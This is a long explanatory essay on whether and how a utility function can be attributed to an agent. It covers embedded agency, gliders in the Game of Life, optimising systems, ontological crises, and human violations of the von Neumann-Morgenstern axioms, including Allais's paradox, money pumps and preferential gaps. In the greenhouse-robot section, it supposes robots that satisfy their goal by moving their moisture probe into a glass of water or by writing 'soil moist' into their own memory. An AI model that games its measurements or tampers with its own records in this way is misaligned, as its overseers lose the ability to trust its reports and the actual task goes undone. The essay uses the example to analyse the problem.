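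Another commenter noticed that the combined function only ranked outcomes, so it couldn't compare a middling outcome with an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that it would have to rank lotteries over outcomes. Ku also said the first version assumes that something else, such as an oracle or the AI's own model of the world, has already determined what things the world contains.

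## Where an agent ends and what its utility function is about

Ku's procedure requires someone to mark out the brains beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer is given a policy, which makes sense only once someone has decided what counts as a situation and what counts as an action. A rule that took the cubic metre of meadow as its input would start without these distinctions, so it would first have to determine which particles make up the mouse and what kind of thing the mouse's utility function ranks.

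### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe two agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy acts in the real world, so she is part of what she is trying to change.

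Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic, and the corridor agent and AIXI are dualistic too. Emmy is an embedded agent. She has no well-defined inputs and outputs. She is smaller than her world, so she can't store an exact model of it. She can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

Choosing is easy to define for an agent in Alexei's position. The corridor agent compares what would happen if it went left or right, and the transition rule covers both cases because it accepts any move as input. Emmy's move, by contrast, is a fact about her world. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will go left, the usual formula for the expected result of going right requires dividing by the probability that she goes right, which is zero.

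Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that cares only about money but takes a $5 bill over a $10 bill because of how it reasons about itself. The agent knows its own program. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. Consider the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If the agent proved this, it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, whenever we can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, we can prove the statement. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. An observer who inferred its preferences from its choice would wrongly conclude that it prefers $5 to $10.

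What an embedded agent seems to want can also depend on where we think it ends. Suppose two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences. Each can pay $1 to give the other $2, and both do. If Emmy is one of the robots, she has given away a dollar, which looks generous. But if she is the program running in both, she has spent $2 and received $4, which looks like ordinary self-interest.

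### Looking for a glider

John Conway's Game of Life has no built-in boundary between an agent and its environment. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together by the same rule. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead on the next step. The starting pattern determines everything that follows, and some patterns can carry out any computation, according to Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life*. A large enough pattern could therefore run the corridor agent's program, although the rule is only about cells. Caspar Oesterheld has used cellular automata for the same reason, in trying to define what a physical system prefers.

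The glider is the smallest pattern that travels. According to the wiki page *Glider*, it has five live cells in a 3 × 3 box, and every four steps it returns to the same shape, one cell away diagonally. After eight steps, none of its live cells are ones it started with, so the glider can't be a fixed set of cells. At any one step, it might be the five live cells, the whole box, or the live cells and every cell that touches one of them. That last set has 22 cells, and a stray live cell among them could change what happens next. If the glider is the box, its inputs come from the 16 cells around it, but if it is only the five live cells, some of its inputs come from inside the box. Its actions are even harder to identify, because the same rule applies to the glider's cells as to all others.

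The cognitive scientist Randall Beer takes the glider as given and studies what can happen to it. His *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) divides the possible disturbances to a glider into those that destroy it and those that don't, and uses its reactions to the second kind to map what it could "know" about its surroundings. *Bittorio revisited* (2019) works out every life a glider can have in sufficiently small grids. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, derives the conditions for a glider's survival from the glider's organisation. But having such conditions is no evidence that a glider wants to survive, since a rock also survives some blows and not others.

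Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, points out that Beer's work does not define in general which structures count as things. Such a definition matters when two gliders collide and one comes out, because it would determine whether that glider is either of the originals. Biehl argues that any definition must allow a thing to extend over space and time, to move from cell to cell, and to be different or absent in a history that began differently. The usual way of modelling an agent, as a fixed list of variables, does not meet these requirements.

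Biehl proposes that a thing is a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Soap bubbles fit this definition too, so an agent must also act, perceive and pursue goals. Action is puzzling in a world where the rule determines everything that happens, so Biehl defines it by comparing the pattern with others that could have been in its place. A pattern acts at a given moment if a different pattern could have occurred in exactly the same surroundings and would have gone on differently. A glider in an otherwise empty grid meets this condition, because a glider pointing another way could have been there without changing any cell outside the box around it. For perception, two surroundings count as the same if they have the same effect on what the pattern becomes.

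Biehl tried these definitions only on two tiny systems, each with two variables and three time steps. Even in these systems, some of the things the definitions identified were counterintuitive, one of the actions raised doubts about its definition, and what a thing perceived could depend on an arbitrary choice between overlapping patterns. Biehl didn't define the pursuit of goals, so the method can't yet produce a utility function.

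### Systems that head somewhere

Perhaps we can look for goals without first finding an agent. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of targets, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A closed building site with builders, bricks and a blueprint qualifies, because if someone knocks down a wall, the builders put it back up. A satellite doesn't qualify, because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

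Flint's definition excludes the rock on the beach, unlike the triviality argument. The rock stays in its current state, but it wouldn't reach that state from a wide range of others. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would also lift it over a fence, so adding the robot makes the system more robust.

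The definition applies to the whole system, and Flint doesn't expect every such system to divide into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. This division works for a robot moving a vase, but not for a growing tree. A person trying to get rich would fail without a liver, yet it would be odd to say that the liver is trying to get rich. For Flint, asking which organ does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Treating the system as a whole avoids the boundary problem, but a preference utilitarian needs to know who has the goal.

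In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar make part of Flint's idea precise. They treat both the agent and its surroundings as patterns of cells. To work out what an agent would do elsewhere, they paste its pattern into another grid. A third pattern, the mask, marks which cells to replace. By default, it covers the agent's live cells and a border one cell wide. An agent is robust for a target if the grid reaches that target whichever surroundings, from some set, the agent is placed in. For example, a pattern called an eater can absorb gliders that fly into it. If the surroundings contain only gliders heading towards the eater, the grid always ends up empty apart from the eater.

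At first they also counted the empty grid as an optimising system, because small scattered groups of live cells die out and leave it empty again. They then realised that such groups also die out in the empty space around any other finite pattern, so every finite pattern would count. One commenter accepted this, arguing that if two distant planets are bound to collide, the universe is heading for that collision whatever people on Earth do. That may be a reasonable use of "optimising", but we can't use it to work out what anyone wants.

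The eater also has many targets. A grid that always ends with only the eater also always ends with fewer than a hundred live cells. Krakovna and Kumar suggest looking for the smallest target, but they haven't settled how to measure size. They could use the number of grids in the target, the number of live cells in those grids, or the length of the shortest description. Dovetail says in *Defining optimization* that no formal definition of an optimising system is generally accepted yet.

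### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on more than the system itself. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that judging each condition requires a choice that the system doesn't determine, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

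Where an agent ends can depend on what it is doing. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model. To say that it has a goal, we need some principle for dismissing trivial goals, such as a broken thermostat's "goal" of always setting the temperature to 20 degrees. Whether it adapts depends on what we count as a change. A policy that gives different moves in different cells can be described as adapting to its position or as following a fixed rule.

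Where we draw an agent's boundary can reverse what we say it wants. Suppose a robot's control chip always sends the signal "left", towards the crumb, but someone has crossed the wires to the wheels, so the robot rolls right and reaches the cheese. If we draw the boundary around the whole robot, the agent always goes for the cheese. If we draw it around the chip, and the chip's model assumes normal wiring, the agent is trying to reach the crumb and failing.

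Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames to later work. Velocity also depends on a frame, but physicists have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for agency. The paper's examples also don't fully support its claim that the choices are "arbitrary", because two reasonable boundaries can lead to different conclusions about a robot with crossed wires but the same conclusion about most mice. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest one could formalise Dennett's idea and prefer frames that help us predict or explain.

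### Four things a utility function can rank

Even after we fix the agent's boundary, we still have to choose what its utility function ranks. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* assumes a clean boundary and describes a loop across it. The state of the environment produces an observation, the observation changes the agent's internal state, the internal state leads to an action, and the action changes the environment. A utility function can rank any of these four, or some combination. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible ranks states of the environment. One that wants only to be happy ranks its internal states, one that wants a perfect virtual reality ranks observations, and one that wants only to twitch ranks actions.

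Suppose four robots each look after a greenhouse. Each has a moisture probe in the soil and opens a tap when the probe reads "dry":

- The first wants the soil to be moist.
- The second wants the probe to read "moist".
- The third wants its memory to contain the entry "soil moist".
- The fourth wants to open the tap whenever its memory says that the soil is dry.

In an ordinary greenhouse, all four robots behave the same way. If someone leaves a glass of water on the bench, the second robot can move the probe into the glass and stop watering, while the first leaves the probe where it is. If the hose comes off the tap, the first robot puts it back on, but the fourth keeps opening the tap. If the third robot gets access to its own memory, it can write the entry itself.

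These tests work only if the robots understand their new options. If the second robot doesn't know that the probe would read "moist" in the glass, it goes on watering the soil like the first. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* points out that we can usually explain the results in another way too. If Alice refuses to enter a perfect simulation, we could say that she cares about the real world, or that she cares only about her observations and intensely dislikes the observation of entering a simulation. Both explanations fit her behaviour, but the second needs a special exception, so the essay uses simplicity to choose between them. For a thermostat, we can't choose by simplicity, because each reading corresponds to exactly one internal state, which makes wanting a certain reading as simple as wanting a certain internal state.

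### When the model changes

The first greenhouse robot needs a model of the world that contains soil, just as Hibbard's model-based utility functions need a model to score. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) asks what happens when an agent replaces its model with a better one. His example is an agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. When the agent switches from classical to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an "ontology" is the set of things that exist according to a model.

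His remedy is to translate each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, then average the old utilities over that distribution. He looks for translations in both directions that let each model match the other's predictions about the effects of actions and what the agent will see as closely as possible.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A program searched for good translations from ten random starting points. The best one matched each new end to the corresponding old end, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It matched the new middle cell to the old second and third with a probability of about one half each. The right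 end keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as we would hope.

The translation looks less natural with a different goal. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. The same translation gives the new fourth cell a value of 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. That is right if it wanted to be next to the right end, but wrong if it wanted to be two steps from the left end. Both descriptions fit the same cell in the old corridor, so the agent's behavior there could not show which it wanted. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and it is too slow for large models.

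An observer can face this problem even if the agent never changes its mind. If a villager wants to please the spirit of the river, an observer who doesn't believe in spirits has to either translate that desire into something else or report that nothing could satisfy it.

People cope with many changes of this kind. Demski and Garrabrant suggest this is because everything we value belongs to high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs. A man who wants his daughter to be happy doesn't need a new desire when he learns quantum mechanics, because he never thought of her in terms of particles. They also want an account of what happens when the high-level model itself changes radically, as it would if the villager stopped believing in spirits.

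### Preferences without complete worlds

Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) goes further and questions whether utility must be defined over complete worlds at all. Demski criticises a view he calls reductive utility, in which each possible world is a full physical configuration of the universe, preferences are a function from these worlds to numbers, and a computer can calculate that function to any accuracy. Under this view, if the universe consists of quarks and a woman cares about beauty, her utility function must contain a procedure for detecting beauty in arrangements of quarks.

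Demski's alternative uses a framework developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Their agent has probabilities and utilities for propositions, such as "we have a picnic on Saturday". It can combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not", but it never needs one that describes a whole world. The utilities have to fit together like this:

V(E) = P(A | E) × V(E and A) + P(not A | E) × V(E and not A)

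If a dry picnic is worth 10, a wet one is worth 2, and the chance of dry weather is 70%, the picnic must be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. The woman could divide the dry picnic further, into picnics with and without wasps, and their weighted average would still have to be 10, but she can stop dividing whenever she likes. The reductive view derives her utility for the picnic from the utilities of all the worlds that contain it. Here, by contrast, her judgement about the picnic is as basic as any other, so a goal about beauty can refer directly to beauty.

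Demski also wants to allow some goals that no program can calculate from a complete history. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. If the agent never pressed the button, a program reading the endless record of days would never finish. But the agent can calculate its expected utility from probabilities, without the whole record. Say it starts with a 1/4 chance of never pressing the button and, if it does press it, expects to do so on day 1 with probability 1/2, on day 2 with probability 1/4 and so on. Its expected utility is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. After three days without a press, the chance that it ever will has fallen to 3/11, and its expected utility is about −4.5. Pressing the button immediately is worth 10, so the agent presses it.

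In a critical review posted below the essay, the reviewer accepts that ontology is a real problem but finds the solution incomplete, because Demski would still have to specify the language of the propositions and how their utilities change as the agent learns. The reviewer thinks that another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, can solve the problem while keeping utility functions, though it has its own drawbacks. The reviewer also changes the button example so that the button goes down when a randomly chosen computer program halts. A computer can simulate each day, but no algorithm can calculate the probability that the button ever goes down. Working with propositions therefore doesn't always make the agent's task possible.

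Demski later acknowledged combining three separate points into a false dichotomy for illustration: that beliefs can be about events without complete worlds, that utilities can be too, and that uncomputable utility functions then seem less strange. The second point matters most for an attribution function, and it doesn't depend on the button example. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have even an approximate utility function, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. An attribution function that assigned such expectations to a mouse wouldn't have to rank every possible universe for it, but would still have to determine which propositions the mouse can consider and whether any of them is about cheese.

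### Boundaries that are good enough

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* concedes that the boundary it assumes is part of our description, not of the world. A commenter on the essay disagrees, citing Andrew Critch's attempt to define boundaries mathematically using a version of the Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once we know the blanket's state, learning about one side tells us nothing more about the other.

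A living cell comes close to this. To predict what will happen inside a cell in the next second, a biologist needs to know its contents and what is crossing its membrane, but hardly anything else about its surroundings. Moving the boundary by a few molecules makes almost no difference. Likewise, few of our conclusions about a mouse depend on whether we count its whiskers or gut bacteria as part of it. A vague boundary can therefore be useful, as long as the desires we attribute to the agent stay much the same wherever we reasonably draw it.

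Companies show that several useful boundaries can exist at once. Suppose a car maker owns the firm that supplies its engines. If we draw the boundary around the engine firm, a higher price for engines is better. If we draw it around the whole group, the price makes no difference, because the money only moves from one account to another. Accountants keep books for both, but the two boundaries go with different utility functions. We may therefore be able to say what the engine firm wants, but we can't say what "the system in this building" wants until someone says which system they mean.

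## Whether real preferences satisfy the axioms

Suppose we have chosen an agent, such as the engine firm or one particular mouse, and decided what kind of thing its utility function would rank. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies that function only if the agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms. Psychologists and economists have tested the axioms on people for more than seventy years and found that people violate some of them systematically.

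### A certain million dollars

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two choices that test independence. Imagine that someone will draw one ticket from a hundred. You choose between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
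| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain, and then choose D, because a 10% chance of winning feels much like an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing A over B requires

u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1), so 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5)

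Choosing D over C requires

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1)

The two conclusions contradict each other whatever the three numbers are, so no utility function on money fits the pattern. In the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Without that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D, so independence requires the same preference in both.

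The pattern doesn't depend on enormous prizes. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version with imaginary prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds. In the first choice 82% took the certain 2,400, in the second 83% took the 2,500 even though it was slightly less likely than the 2,400, and most people did both.

One can keep the utility function by describing the outcomes in more detail. Drawing ticket 1 after choosing B means getting nothing when you could have had a certain million, which may feel worse than getting nothing after choosing D. But without some limit on such descriptions, a utility function will fit any behaviour, as the rock's did. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. An observer who applies this rule first has to decide whether it is reasonable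 to care about regret, and can't tell that from the choices.

Leonard Savage, whose theorem relies on a similar axiom, at first chose A and D. After laying out the tickets as above, he decided he had made a mistake and changed his second answer. Others have looked at the same table and kept both answers.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence against stable preferences comes from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. In 1971 they showed 173 students six pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair had a safe bet, with a high chance of a small prize, and a long shot, with a low chance of a large one. The students chose a bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the students, 127 (73%) asked a higher price for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

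The economists David Grether and Charles Plott reported in 1979 that the reversals persisted with real money and careful controls, which they had suspected would eliminate the effect. One of their pairs of bets offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, with a loss of $1 otherwise, against an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, with a loss of $1.50 otherwise. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85.

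Suppose a student chooses a safe bet over a long shot, but sets a selling price of $3.50 for the safe bet and $5 for the long shot. If a selling price is the amount of cash she likes as much as the bet, her preferences form a cycle: she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, likes the long shot as much as $5, prefers $5 to $3.50, and likes $3.50 as much as the safe bet.

Transitivity may not be the axiom that fails, however. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash, which shows whether their choices alone form a cycle. Only about 10% of the reversals came from such cycles. About two thirds arose because people priced the long shot above a sum of cash that they would choose over it. The size of the prize seems to raise the price people name. So their choices were mostly transitive, but their choices and their prices ranked the same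 bets differently. An attribution function would have to use choices, prices or some mixture of the two, and the theorem assumes that there is only one ranking to find.

### Torn between two careers

Someone can have no preference between two options without finding them equally good. Suppose a woman has offers to train as a nurse and as a carpenter, and after weeks of thought she favours neither. If the two had the same utility for her, adding $500 a year to the nursing offer would make her prefer it to carpentry. But she would probably be just as torn as before, even though she certainly prefers nursing with the extra $500 to nursing without it.

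The philosopher Elliott Thornley calls this a preferential gap in *There are no coherence theorems*. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever one gains an extra dollar, but someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference after a dollar is added to one of them. Completeness forbids such gaps, and Thornley points out that having to choose doesn't remove them. The woman can toss a coin and become a carpenter without coming to think the careers are equally good.

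The test can't rule out that she has a complete ranking she hasn't found yet. But anyone who believes she does has to explain what makes that ranking hers, if it doesn't show in anything she says or chooses.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* uses a definition that also covers machines. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. It has a gap if it lacks a preference between X and Y, and also lacks one between Y and a slightly improved X that it prefers to the original.

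People can also waver for other reasons. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* describes decision field theory, a psychological model in which a person's attention drifts between the possible results of each option until the accumulated pull toward one option passes a threshold. She would waver even if the options' values never changed. A small improvement to one option should make her choose it slightly more often, so an observer would need to see many more choices than anyone makes about a career to distinguish drifting attention from a gap in her preferences.

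### A market with no utility function

A group's preferences can have gaps too, even when every member has a utility function. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth explains that he learned this from financial markets. Hardly anyone can reliably extract money from a good market, and he had understood the coherence arguments to mean that such a system must maximise something. But when he looked for the market's utility function, he found that economists had already shown that it need not have one. In his example, traders who together hold 100 Apple and 100 Google shares end up with 150 of each. Whether they will then swap the shares one for one or two for one depends on how they reached that total, because that affects which traders are rich.

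Two traders are enough to show this. Alice's utility is 2 log p + log m, where p and m are the peppers and mushrooms that she owns, and Bob's is log p + 2 log m. Apart from scale, they have these tastes in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares's account of a debate with Wentworth. A mushroom is worth p/2m peppers to Alice and 2p/m to Bob. Suppose they start as in the first row below, and then trade profitably with outsiders in one of two ways:

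| | Alice | Bob | Together | Value of a mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 peppers, 10 mushrooms | 10 peppers, 20 mushrooms | 30 of each | 1 pepper |
| Alice gains most | 80 peppers, 60 mushrooms | 10 peppers, 30 mushrooms | 90 of each | 2/3 pepper |
| Bob gains most | 30 peppers, 10 mushrooms | 60 peppers, 80 mushrooms | 90 of each | 3/2 peppers |

In every row Alice and Bob value mushrooms equally, so they have no reason to trade with each other. If Alice has gained most, the market will give an outsider a mushroom for a pepper. If Bob has gained most, it will refuse that trade and make the opposite one. A utility function on the market's total holdings would have to rank 91 peppers and 89 mushrooms above 90 of each in the first case and below 90 of each in the second.

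Yet no outsider can trade with this market in a way that leaves it with less of one good and no more of the other. Suppose a series of trades left it with fewer peppers and no more mushrooms. Alice and Bob accept only trades that leave neither of them worse off, so they would be at least as happy as before with less. They could then have done better at the start by dividing their goods as they are divided now and sharing what was left over. That is impossible, because they started with nothing to gain from trading with each other.

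Soares replies that Wentworth gave the function the wrong domain. The market might rank assignments of goods to people, in which case the last two rows are different outcomes and the contradiction disappears. Completeness still fails, because Alice prefers the second row, Bob prefers the third, and the market has no way to compare them.

### Leading an agent into a loss

Defenders of the coherence arguments, which Yudkowsky sets out in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, don't expect such violations to persist in sufficiently capable agents. They need to show that violators face sure losses, and money pumps are meant to show this.

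Gustafsson describes a professor in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because each step up in rank costs only $500 in salary, but she prefers C to A because it pays $1,000 more. Like the shopper who paid to trade fruit in a circle, she pays the dean $20 each time to swap A for C, C for B and B for A.

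She could protect herself by thinking ahead. Suppose for simplicity that only the last swap has a fee. If she held B, she would pay $20 to get A, so swapping C for B would leave her with A and $20 less. She prefers C to that, so she accepts C and stops, and the dean gets no money.

Gustafsson's improved pump works on people who think ahead:

1. The dean offers to end the discussion at once for $20, and the professor keeps A.
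2. If she refuses, he offers her B in exchange for A, with no fee.
3. If she refuses again, he offers her C in exchange for A, also with no fee. If she refuses this too, she keeps A and has paid nothing.

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus $20 and B, and she prefers A minus $20. So she pays, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

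The pump relies on the assumption that only the options still open to the professor should affect her choice. If she resolved in advance to refuse everything, and kept to it, she would lose nothing. Gustafsson argues that such resoluteness has serious problems. His conclusion is also about what rationality requires, so a separate argument is needed to show that real agents will come to meet that requirement.

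There is no true money pump against agents that violate continuity, even in Gustafsson's view. Suppose an agent considers some disaster so bad that no chance of it is small enough to accept. It will pay a penny to avoid a one in ten chance of the disaster, and also to avoid a one in a billion chance. This may be foolish, but each payment removes a risk the agent wants to avoid.

### How an agent with gaps can escape

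According to Thornley, Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so the money-pump case for these axioms depends on whether there is also a pump for completeness.

Suppose a woman is torn between nursing and carpentry, and has a place to train as a nurse. Someone offers to exchange it for a place to train as a carpenter, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer nursing. Then he offers to exchange the carpentry place for a nursing place that pays $500 a year less. She is torn between those too, so she may accept again, and she ends up with a worse nursing place than the one she started with.

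But she doesn't have to accept both offers. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. She has given up the better nursing place, so she refuses the worse one and becomes a carpenter. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the worse nursing place to carpentry.

Thornley argues that the policy can never make her act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turned down X, and the policy now forbids Y, which is worse than X, and leaves her only Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so turning down X left her with only worse options. With foresight, she wouldn't have turned it down.

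Thornley argues more broadly that the theorems people cite in support of coherence arguments do not establish their conclusion. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not involve losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. A policy is undominated if no other policy does better in some circumstances and at least as well in all others. Under the complete class theorem, an undominated policy must maximise expected utility for some set of beliefs, but the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

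Gustafsson agrees that nothing forces an agent with a gap through the pump, and adds that the scheme is a poor one for the exploiter, who may only swap one place for the other. But anyone who accepts both offers still ends up with a worse version of something she could have kept. Thornley's policy also breaks Gustafsson's rule that only the options still open should matter, since it makes the woman's choice depend on what she gave up earlier. Philosophers dispute whether that is a defect, and it isn't obviously irrational to take into account that one has just given up a better version of the thing on offer.

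Other critics note that a woman who follows the policy may look from outside as if she had complete preferences. She took carpentry over the better nursing place and then kept it over the worse one, as someone would who thought carpentry slightly better than both. But if she had first been offered a nursing place in exchange for carpentry, she might equally well have ended up a nurse, and no single ranking explains what she would do in both cases.

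### Gains that an agent passes up

A stronger reply from defenders of coherence arguments is that an agent can waste resources without anyone taking them. Wentworth once argued against this in *Why Subagents?*, claiming that a system with gaps in its preferences behaves like a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto, and that such a committee need not waste anything. Soares changed Wentworth's mind, and Wentworth and David Lorell explain why in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

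In their example John and David share a pizza. From time to time someone offers them a different one, and they accept only if both prefer it. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Anchovy corresponds to carpentry, mushroom to the worse nursing place, and pepperoni to the better one. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom.

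They would do better to sign a contract beforehand. Suppose that over a hundred dinners, dropping John's veto would turn ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy, and dropping David's would turn twenty anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. John gives up his veto, and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his. On average, ten mushroom pizzas become anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so the net effect is ten fewer mushroom pizzas and ten more pepperoni. Each man expects to gain 10 units of utility. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever a system has a gap of this kind, and that a system that keeps making these contracts will end up with a utility function.

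Soares applies the same idea to the market. Suppose it receives two offers. Under the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. Under the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would leave Alice with two more peppers and Bob no worse off. Soares expects sufficiently intelligent traders to accept both and have Alice give Bob one of her extra peppers.

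Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge weaknesses in the pizza argument. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they judge individual offers, and the contract may fail if they expect different offers. Thornley objects that the loss comes from the veto rule. A woman with a nursing place might expect an offer of carpentry, followed by an offer to exchange carpentry for a better nursing place. She would lose out if she took only offers that she strictly preferred to what she had. If she follows Thornley's policy and thinks ahead, she can accept carpentry and then exchange it for the better place, while keeping her preferential gap between nursing and carpentry.

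This is a good answer for a single agent that knows what is coming. It helps less with markets and committees, where different people hold the vetoes and have a reason to bargain. How well bargaining works depends on whether they can make binding agreements. Wentworth remarks that, whatever clever traders would do, the pancreas and the thalamus won't start making side deals over energy. Soares accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, though he thinks this has little bearing on advanced AI.

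### Whether anyone is working the pump

Even a valid money pump changes an agent only if violating the axioms harms the agent enough. The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that it usually does. Someone who wants to exploit cyclic preferences has to know about them, have the right goods to trade, and have no easier method. Fraud, threats and better information also work on agents whose preferences satisfy every axiom.

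Bales also points out that some agents that violate the axioms thrive. Suppose three directors rank three plans from best to worst: the first Z, X, Y, the second X, Y, Z, and the third Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, the same cycle as the professor's. Many boards in very competitive industries vote by majority, so either the risk from cyclic preferences is small or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

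Satisfying the axioms also has disadvantages. Checking a very large set of preferences for consistency takes computation that an agent could use for something else. If an agent with cyclic preferences designs its own successor, it may even have a reason to leave the cycle in place, because a successor without it would sometimes pay to reverse a trade that the original agent wanted. Bales concludes that we should expect pressure towards maximising expected utility, strongest in situations that an agent often meets and where others could exploit it, but that this pressure won't necessarily make the agent maximise expected utility fully.

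People seem to fit this description. A commenter on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* wondered why nobody had become rich by running money pumps on the public, and suggested that most people ignore clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick. A person can protect herself this way even if her preferences remain cyclic.

### What is left when an axiom fails

An agent that breaks an axiom may still have preferences with a definite mathematical form, and the form depends on which axiom fails. If only independence fails, a function can still rank all lotteries, but it isn't an average of utilities. Lara Buchak has developed a theory of this kind, in which an agent has a utility function and also an attitude to risk. The value of a lottery is the utility of its worst prize, plus each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that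 well. Take r(p) = p², which gives little weight to unlikely improvements, and let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. Allais's four options then have these values:

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

A beats B and D beats C, as in the common pattern. To describe someone with these preferences, an attribution function would have to return both r and u, and an observer would have to distinguish r from u using the same choices.

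If an agent's preferences violate transitivity and really do form a cycle, no utility function can represent them, because each option in the cycle would need a higher number than the next, and the last a higher number than the first.

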